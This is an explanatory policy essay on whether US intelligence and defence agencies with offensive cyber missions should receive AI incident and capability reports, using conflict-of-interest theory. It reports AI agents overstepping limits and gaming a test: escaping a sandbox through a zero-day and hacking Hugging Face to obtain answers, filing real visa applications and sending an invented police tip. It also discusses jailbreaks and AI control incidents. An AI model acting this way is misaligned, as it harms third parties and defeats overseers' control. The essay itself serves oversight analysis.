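# Should agencies that pursue offensive AI receive the reports of AI incidents and dangerous capabilities?

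## Who receives reports about dangerous AI, and what do the reports contain?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have information about their models that outsiders cannot see, such as how a model scored on tests of hacking skill, which safeguards failed, and whether it did anything in testing that nobody asked it to do. Since 2025, several governments have begun asking for this information, and some require parts of it by law. The stated purpose is mitigation, meaning any step that reduces the danger, such as a software patch, a new safeguard, a pause in training or a warning to others.

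In the United States, national security officials are designing the reporting system. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, chairs the task force responsible for it, and a Pentagon undersecretary is building it. The same security establishment buys frontier models and reportedly uses one for offensive cyber operations, which means breaking into, disrupting or attacking an adversary's computers. Information that helps one official fix a vulnerability may help another exploit it, so it matters what the reports contain and who receives them.

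An *incident report* is a notice that an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or took an action that nobody had authorised. A *capability report* is a notice that a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, whether or not any harm has occurred. In practice the two can overlap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the models' offensive skill and had switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity. The agents exploited a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker and therefore unpatched), reached the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to their test. Anyone who reads an incident report on that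 episode also learns that the models can find and use zero-days, and a detailed version would identify the flaw.

What a report contains determines how much it helps an attacker. An account of events, with dates and affected parties, helps little. Test results help more, because they show which model is worth having and for what. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, lets the reader produce the dangerous behaviour until the developer blocks the prompt. If a report describes a software flaw that a model has found, an attacker can use the flaw immediately against anyone who runs the software, until the maker fixes it and users install the fix.

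Fuller reports serve safety better, but they also reveal more to an agency that pursues offensive AI. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to learn how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, how their safeguards differed from those on public versions, and how long the company took to detect and stop the breach. The answers would help authorities judge how worried to be, but they would also describe what an unreleased model does with its restrictions off. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that reports grow more sensitive as they grow more useful. He is concerned about plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors reading them, but his reasoning also applies to an agency with an offensive mission.

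### How the American system arose

Until October 2026, developers' dealings with Washington were largely voluntary. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June directed the FBI and the intelligence director's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provided for a voluntary clearinghouse to find and validate software flaws and coordinate the patches. The working group behind it consists of the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before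 anyone else* adds that the NSA will rate new models against a secret benchmark to decide which count as frontier models. An intelligence agency therefore had a role in judging capabilities and handling software flaws before anyone proposed a general system for reporting incidents.

More voluntary arrangements followed. In August the government and the largest companies agreed on a framework for official review of frontier models, but the government kept the text private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). OpenAI published its own scheme for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended), along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). On 29 September the White House presented an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working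 with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

President Trump established the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI strategy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, whereas in the research literature "superintelligence" usually means a system far beyond human ability. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, pointed out that the post has him leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency; Scott Kupor, the government's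 head of personnel; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, who is a vice chair of the force.

The force had its first case within five days. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been reviewing transcripts of its own tests since July. According to the company's post, excerpted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), the reviewers began with cybersecurity tests and then widened the search to any test in which Claude could have reached the internet. In one case a model could not use the practice copy of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. The State Department said it had received 20 visa applications from an Anthropic model, 19 in August and one in May. (PJ Media dates the August applications to 2025, but MeriTalk, citing the *New York Times*, dates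 them to 2026.) All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none.

On 18 July, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the company also described models that had used basic software flaws to run commands and had bypassed restrictions on certain public data. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair based on the public description. The cases contained very little that would help an agency interested in attack, since an unfinished visa form doesn't show how to break into a system.

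On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its findings, the White House's AI task force declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair the harm and prevent it from happening again. It said that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) was first to report that the task force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October. The members commissioned the President's science advisers to study AI risk, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

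They also gave Michael the task of designing the reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the system's intended scope as early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. Jailbreak reports matter more here than the visa forms because a useful one normally has to include the prompt, or enough about it for someone to reproduce the result. A channel that carries such reports will therefore carry working methods for removing a model's restrictions.

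### What "not optional" means in law

A White House task force cannot bind private companies by issuing a statement, although Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, called the demand a mandate, and other outlets followed them. A legal duty to report needs a statute, or a rule or order based on one, and the press accounts cite none. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, writes that the task force described reporting as a national security obligation, but that its statement specified neither penalties nor a means of enforcement. According to Stan, who cites Bloomberg, participants in the meeting of 15 October did not discuss any new laws or rules. Two days later Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests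 that reporting was not yet mandatory.

The demand still has some force. Ferguson's commission can act against companies under consumer protection law. The Justice Department has also formed a task force on the misuse of AI, which will be the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. A developer that hid a serious incident would be taking a real risk, but under laws about other matters, which don't specify what it must report or by when.

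It is just as unclear who receives the reports. In Ghaffary's account, officials required companies to fix the problem and notify the *affected parties*, which would be the State Department for an incident involving a visa form and Hugging Face for a break-in there. The force also expects companies to notify it directly. Anthropic informed the force, the White House and each agency concerned. None of these accounts names a permanent office that receives and stores the reports.

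Progress since then has been slow, at least in public. On 4 November Michael promised that the force would set out all the laws that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He argued that without a framework the public could trust, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that would kill the industry. The force met again on 12 November, and Michael spoke of progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The threat made in October had already softened by then, as officials at the meeting also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for twelve months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic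 account of Bloomberg's reporting.

As of early December 2026, these public accounts describe work in progress and mention no finished protocol, no reporting form and no limits on what the eventual recipient may do with the information. If the 120 days run from the adoption of the charter, the force's recommendations are due in mid-February 2027.

### The guidance of October 2026

One federal document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), does name recipients. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, published it with the NSA and CISA the day after the force's first meeting. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, and its definitions are the closest thing to an official American vocabulary for the subject.

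The central term, "SI control incident", means an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or preserves human oversight. The event counts whether or not it harms anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies distinguish both from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. The Hugging Face attack was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. An agent that made an unauthorised payment might cause a control incident without any hacking.

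The word "uninstructed" narrows the definition of a control incident. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. The same goes for a model with a deliberate backdoor. In TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of a security company calls this a blind spot. The exclusion also means that jailbreaks are not control incidents, nor are test results showing that a model could help to build a weapon. The October definitions therefore cover incident reports, but they cover capability reports only when the capability shows up in an incident. Michael's system is wider because it includes hacks and jailbreaks.

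The National Law Review recommends that a developer first tell the parties whose systems its agent compromised, including those it used only to reach its final target. The developer should then meet existing legal duties, such as reporting cyber incidents to CISA and law enforcement. Finally, it should voluntarily send AI-specific information about incidents and near-misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests AI models, and to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus more on what the agent did without authorization and why than on which systems it compromised. CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

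A developer that follows the advice in full thus gives its account to both a civilian standards body and an intelligence agency. The account need not contain much of offensive value, since an explanation of why an agent strayed mainly interests people trying to prevent the next case. The supporting evidence can have more offensive value. The agencies advise developers to preserve model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), logs, reasoning traces and the actions that controls blocked, as far as an investigation needs them. The advice is for the company to keep this evidence itself, but having a complete file makes requests for it more likely.

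The guidance covers software flaws separately. Before restarting its agents, a developer should patch or report any vulnerability they exploited. It can patch its own software but can only report a flaw in someone else's. That report might go to the software's maker, CISA or the clearinghouse planned in June, where the NSA also has a seat. The choice of recipient matters more for offensive use than anything in the narrative part of a report.

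NIST plans to update its general advice on incident response and to study what reporting and information sharing AI incidents require, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Receiving agencies elsewhere

Other governments send reports to different kinds of office. In the table, "civilian" means a body with no military or foreign intelligence mission.

| Regime | Receiving agency | Status of reporting | Type |
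|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services | Required by law | Civilian |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Required by law from January 2027 | Civilian |
| Illinois (SB 315) | State agency | Required by law | Civilian |
| European Union (AI Act) | European AI Office, part of the European Commission | Required by law, with disputed scope | Civilian |
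| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology department | Voluntary | Civilian |
| Australia | Planned regulator | Not yet in operation | Civilian |

The three state laws share a narrow definition of the "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Arnold and Llerena count four triggers. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack meets all those conditions. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer has to submit little more than its date and a short summary. A state office could do little with so brief a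 report, whether to misuse it or to prevent another incident.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the European AI Office, so a civilian regulator can receive notice of a serious cyber incident from an American developer. Reporting is slow whoever receives the reports. The TechRadar piece counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of one that had reached a government health portal.

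The first recipient may also pass a report on. Arnold and Llerena argue that states should share what they learn with the federal government, which has the expertise and standing to deal with threats to national security, and they criticise state laws that restrict such sharing. They add that the EU's AI Act lets European authorities exchange information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Their aim is to get warnings to people who can act on them. Under their proposal, though, a report that a developer filed with an emergency office in California could reach the same federal agencies that pursue offensive AI, unless a rule on its use still applied after it was shared.

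## Do the same agencies use AI for attack?

The NSA and the Pentagon both carry out cyberattacks as part of their ordinary work. Both have also obtained frontier models, and according to press reports from June 2026, the NSA was adapting one of them for offensive use. Those reports rely on unnamed sources and don't establish whether the agency has yet used the model against a real foreign target.

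### Who attacks, and who only oversees

The NSA gathers much of its intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, and it also protects the government's own classified systems. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, defends Pentagon networks and attacks those of adversaries. Their legal authorities are separate, roughly espionage for the NSA and military operations for Cyber Command, but one officer leads both. Chomsky's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* identifies him as General Joshua Rudd. Any capability report that reaches the director of the NSA therefore also reaches the commander of Cyber Command.

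Cyber Command wants its operators to be able to use any model they like. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, described infrastructure for swapping between models from any vendor, even "an open-source made-in-China model". His remarks could apply to defence or attack, since the command does both. Its wider overhaul, CYBERCOM 2.0, has the more aggressive stated aim of "delivering lethality at the speed of cyber", as quoted in *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, a Fair Observer opinion piece.

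The NSA also gains access to models by helping to test them. Its director decides when to share the results of the secret benchmark with developers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). A developer can decline to hand over its model but can't contest the label of "covered frontier model", as the head of a think tank complained on X (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August, "We want access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The testing framework is still private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model in its operations after a company submits it for testing.

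The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is the least directly involved in attacks. It sets priorities and budgets for the intelligence agencies and leaves hacking to them. Clayton's office would not use a capability report to build a weapon itself, but some agencies he oversees might.

The NSA and Cyber Command are both part of the Pentagon, which signed most of the contracts described below. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is designing the reporting system. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in June Michael called the weaponisation of models a concern. At the time, the Pentagon was in court with a developer that had refused to lift two limits on military use.

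### The contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts to develop AI for national security work. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon could spend much less.

According to TechSpot, the dispute began in negotiations with Anthropic over a $200 million contract, when the administration demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to cut the company off, and Anthropic still refused. Neither exclusion covered hacking into foreign networks, so Anthropic could keep both exclusions and still supply a model for that purpose.

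Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. He issued the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing it publicly, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court, with opposite results.

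Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that an "adversary" could compromise a national security system. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under this statute, and on 27 August the court ruled it invalid. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out on AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A permanent injunction now blocks the designation under section 3252.

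The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this Act by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the government cited as evidence: researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a refusal in the middle of an operation could cost lives. The majority thought this fear was reasonable and held that the law does not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law does require it.

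The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out. The judges also thought the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection to its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

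Under the majority's reasoning, a safeguard that makes a model refuse a request can count as a security risk to the military. A developer might add the same safeguard to mitigate an incident. On 20 October, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued in their brief that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also thought the Pentagon had made its decision first and found reasons for it afterwards.

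The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can tell its contractors to remove Anthropic's products, though Mondaq advises contractors that they must comply only when a contracting officer directs them in writing.

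The Pentagon found other suppliers in the meantime. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and, according to TechSpot, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies will make their models and other technology available on classified networks, including those for top secret operations. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes the agreements but does not give their value. A model on a top secret network can help plan an attack, but it can also translate intercepted messages or summarise intelligence, and the agreements alone do not show which uses the Pentagon intends.

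### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

Mythos is an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to around 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named, because it considered the model too dangerous for wider release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was the first to report that the NSA was using Mythos despite the blacklist. In it, an unnamed source said the agency was among the organisations Anthropic had not named. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the blacklist did not cover deliveries to the NSA.

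Axios reported that in late April the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had the model, but CISA did not, despite its defensive duties. In Britain, the NSA's counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute, so sending the model to a civilian institute did not keep it from the intelligence services.

The NSA's first reported use of Mythos was defensive. It ran the model on its own systems and then began testing Microsoft's for flaws, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems within hours, during an exercise in which intelligence agencies probed their own defences. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, cautions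 that finding a weakness is different from exploiting it, and that the official did not claim Mythos had exploited any.

Chomsky reports that Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, went further, saying that by Rudd's account a newer version called Mythos 5 had entered almost all of the agency's systems within several hours. Because Warner spoke under his own name, his statement is strong evidence that the NSA had the model. It is weaker evidence of exactly what happened in the test, since his account was secondhand.

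The *Financial Times* reported in June 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations". It also reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the model and customise it for particular applications. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* describes the newspaper's sources as "people familiar with the arrangement". One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA declined to confirm or deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

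The newspaper's account did not establish whether the engineers help with live hacking, or whether the NSA uses Mythos in active campaigns at all. Other outlets have made this less clear. The Decoder's headline refers to operations "against China and Iran", but its article says only that Mythos could be used to break into networks there. TechRepublic says the agency has begun to explore offensive use. These articles retell the newspaper's report, so they add no confirmation of it.

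Several separate reports and a named senator support the claim that the NSA has had access to Mythos, so it is well supported. The claim that the agency has been preparing the model for use in attacks is plausible and fits its mission, but relies on one newspaper's unnamed sources. The public accounts don't establish that Mythos has been used to break into a foreign government's network.

The NSA's current access is uncertain too. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in late June after the White House imposed limits, though staff may still have been able to use earlier versions, according to two unnamed people cited in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

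### Private companies and the August memorandum

On 12 August 2026 President Trump opened offensive cyber operations to private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme that lets vetted American companies, under government control, secretly enter the systems of foreign criminal groups to collect intelligence, or disrupt and destroy those systems. The National Coordination Center, part of the Department of Homeland Security, manages the programme.

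Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and give written approval before a company acts. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Companies must sign a contract with one of the two departments. That department may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks the terms.

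The permitted targets are foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. They exclude any group that belongs to a foreign government or works wholly under its direction, but officials are to assume that no such link exists unless they have clear intelligence of one. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, saw no clear limit on which crimes count, according to IST's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026).

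The memorandum does not mention AI models or the reporting of AI incidents. Just Security notes that nothing in it excludes operations by AI agents, and expects the administration to be open to them. Under the memorandum, a participating company may receive threat information that other firms collected "in the course of those entities' normal business activities", and use it to propose an operation. A security firm's records of attacks on its customers could therefore help a contractor choose a target. The programme is also in the same department as CISA, one of the places where a developer might report a software flaw.

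Little of this seems to have started. The operating procedures were due within 60 days, by 11 October. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that on 15 October the administration was still preparing to hire the programme's leaders and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

The companies' legal protection is also doubtful. American law prohibits unauthorised access to computers but exempts lawful investigative and intelligence work by government agencies. Lawyers quoted in The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad* note that no court has decided whether the exemption covers private firms working for the government. Bailey said companies were "buying a lot of risk without much protection", since the US government cannot shield them from foreign law.

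At the same event in August, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology said that the administration had shown no budget for the programme. Congress has openly funded related work through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, which provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific and $250 million to expand Cyber Command's AI work. The $1 billion provision does not mention AI, and the $250 million could pay for either defence or attack, so we can't tell from either figure how much the United States spends on offensive AI.

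### Autonomous, chemical and biological weapons

All this evidence concerns computer networks. Capability reports may also cover weapons, for which both the law and the evidence are different.

No treaty specifically bans fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 allows the armed forces to develop them after senior review, provided that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A contract for "all lawful purposes" could therefore include such weapons, which is why Anthropic's exclusion of them mattered. The Pentagon's refusal to accept that exclusion is evidence that officials wanted to keep the option open, but not that they have put a frontier model in control of a weapon. TechRepublic mentions a report that the Pentagon used Claude before and during the Iran war, but it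 may have been used for analysis or planning.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid their members from ever developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The United States belongs to both and has made such work a crime. Defensive research remains legal, including work on vaccines, detectors and protective clothing. The Pentagon could therefore have a legitimate use for a report that an AI model gives dangerous help with pathogens.

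Offensive use is a much stronger worry for reports about hacking than for reports about pathogens or nerve agents. An American official who used a capability report to build a biological weapon would be committing a crime, whereas an NSA official who used a reported software flaw to spy on a foreign government could be doing the agency's legally assigned job. Treaties can still fail to prevent weapons programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it.

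### The case for offensive use

Supporters of these programmes point first to adversaries. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyberdefence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He wanted the Commerce Department to have a role in AI policy too. The NSA's reported use of Mythos was based on the similar reasoning that an early advantage is valuable because rivals will use such systems.

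Rivals do seem to be using AI for attack. Just Security lists a Chinese-linked espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude did most of the work, and an August 2026 attack on Taiwan that investigators suspect Chinese-linked groups carried out with AI agents. The attributions are uncertain, as they usually are in this field, but it is hard to dispute that rivals are using AI this way. According to Semafor, the best open models are less than a year behind the frontier, so American restraint would not keep the capability from others for long, and any advantage the NSA gains from a particular model will be brief.

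The article in Just Security accepts that the government will use AI offensively but warns that its AI agents could escape control, hit the wrong systems or provoke a military response. It recommends realistic testing, a way to shut the agents down, tamper-proof logs and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. An agency that runs such agents would have its own safety reasons to study incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

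Officials also argue that offensive work helps defence, because people who know how to break into a system know what needs fixing. The tests of Mythos on classified networks support this, but the agencies that found the flaws were responsible for the systems and had strong reason to repair them. When the NSA finds a flaw in commercial software that an adversary also uses, the public benefits only if the agency tells the maker, and the agency may then lose a way into the adversary's systems.

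## Is this a conflict of interest, and when would mitigation and offensive use pull apart?

An agency that learns of a software flaw can help the maker fix it or keep it secret to use in an attack. Whether that choice gives the agency a conflict of interest depends on how we define the term. Much of the careful work on the definition comes from medicine, because doctors and researchers owe a duty to patients while many also take money from drug companies.

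Later work builds on the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's account in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), which describes a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's health, and a secondary interest might be a consulting fee. There is usually nothing wrong with the fee in itself, but it becomes a problem when the doctor gives it more weight than the patient's health.

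The Institute of Medicine's 2009 *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence, so a conflict exists even if nobody is influenced. The committee behind it also consulted the work of the philosopher Michael Davis. On his account, a conflict arises when one party relies on another to exercise judgement on its behalf, and the second party, which can be a person or an organisation, has an interest that tends to make its judgement less reliable. A clerk who stamps every form that arrives has no conflict under this definition, because the job requires no judgement.

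The National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* deals with organisations separately. One of its cases is the University of Pennsylvania, where a research institute ran the gene transfer trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died in 1999. The institute's director had founded the company that developed the treatment, and the company contributed $25 million to the institute's annual budget. The university and several of its officials also had a financial interest in the company. These ties would matter even if nobody at the institute was greedy, because its income depended on a company with a stake in the results.

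The committee was writing about money, so its definition has to be extended to cover a security agency. A zero-day brings an agency no revenue, but it gives the agency access to foreign networks, which brings success at the job and standing within the government. The committee does count professional advancement and recognition as secondary interests, and explains that rules focus on money mainly because money is easier to measure. Secondary interests can also arise inside government. In a parliamentary system, a prime minister who controls members' jobs and salaries can influence their judgement without any private money.

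For a receiving agency, the primary interest is mitigation. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton described the reporting process that way in October, saying officials had told Anthropic to assist the organisations its agents had affected, patch their systems and prevent a repetition. The secondary interest is offensive use. The Pentagon office that signed contracts with four developers in 2025 became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and its head described its mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). That wording covers attack as well as defence.

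### Misconduct, double missions and private stakes

People who are told they have a conflict of interest often take it as an accusation. The committee saw this among doctors and answered that the term describes a person's situation, not misconduct. If a gift changes what a doctor prescribes, the doctor may be guilty of malpractice or of taking a kickback, and different procedures apply. So an official's promise never to misuse a report doesn't show that there is no conflict.

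The committee also explained why rules shouldn't depend on examining motives. Outsiders can rarely establish why somebody made a decision, and a serious attempt to find out would be slow and intrusive. By the time a competent judge could assess the decision, the damage might already have happened. These problems are worse in intelligence work, where outsiders often don't know that anyone made a decision.

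A harder question is whether an agency with two official missions has a conflict of interest or what the committee calls a conflict of obligation. In a conflict of obligation, two duties require different actions and neither clearly outranks the other. The committee's example is a doctor whose patient has a contagious disease. The doctor has a duty to keep the patient's confidence and a duty to protect the people the patient might infect.

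The NSA as a whole looks more like this doctor than like one with a consulting fee. The government has openly assigned it both espionage and the protection of classified systems, and nobody can say in advance which should take priority. But a reporting channel has a narrower purpose than the whole agency. If officials collect reports to reduce danger, mitigation comes first for that information, even if it doesn't come first in everything the agency does. Similarly, a hospital may legitimately make money, but it shouldn't choose a patient's treatment based on profit.

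The answer would change if the law explicitly allowed an agency to use the reports for both mitigation and offensive use. Developers would then know what they were agreeing to, and the agency would have two acknowledged duties to balance. The practical danger would be the same, because permission to keep a flaw for offensive use doesn't make the flaw less dangerous.

An official who owned shares in an AI developer and also chose which models the Pentagon buys would have an ordinary financial conflict. Federal criminal law generally bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, and selling the shares would solve the problem. The institutional conflict comes from the agency's mission, so it would remain even if every official involved were honest and had no financial stake.

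### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that the American reporting system creates a conflict of interest has four premises:

1. Officials ask developers for reports so that someone can reduce the danger.
2. The agencies that receive the reports, or agencies closely tied to them, also want better ways to attack.
3. Some of the reports would help them attack.
4. Using a report for attack sometimes means leaving the danger in place, and the agency has room to choose.

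If all of these are true, an interest in attack could distort decisions about mitigation, which is all that the definition requires.

The agencies seem to have no legal duty to mitigate harms. No known statute sets the purpose of the reporting process, and the agencies' general duty is national security, which includes spying. But officials have justified their demand for reports by pointing to harms that need repair. Clayton told his interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and to require developers to address harms. The public and the developers that comply are relying on that description.

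The second premise, about the wish to attack, doesn't depend only on the officials in charge of the system, because the information doesn't stay with them. They don't hack anyone themselves, since Clayton's office oversees other agencies and Emil Michael's does research. But the October guidance already directs voluntary reports to the NSA, and the same officer leads the NSA and Cyber Command. Calling national defence a "secondary" interest doesn't imply that it is improper, though defenders may object to the term. The committee regards most secondary interests as legitimate and even desirable, and asks only that they not outweigh the primary interest in decisions where the primary one should govern.

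The reply about the reports' contents is stronger. Most reports would be useless for attack, as Anthropic's incomplete visa applications were. An agency with a frontier model can also look for flaws itself, so one more from a developer's report may add little, and each one should become less valuable as models find flaws faster. Still, a reported flaw has often been shown to be exploitable in a real system, and a developer's newest internal model may find flaws that the agency's version can't. The NSA's access to such models has also been unreliable, since the White House reportedly placed limits on Mythos 5 in June. So some reports, though probably a minority, would help an attacker.

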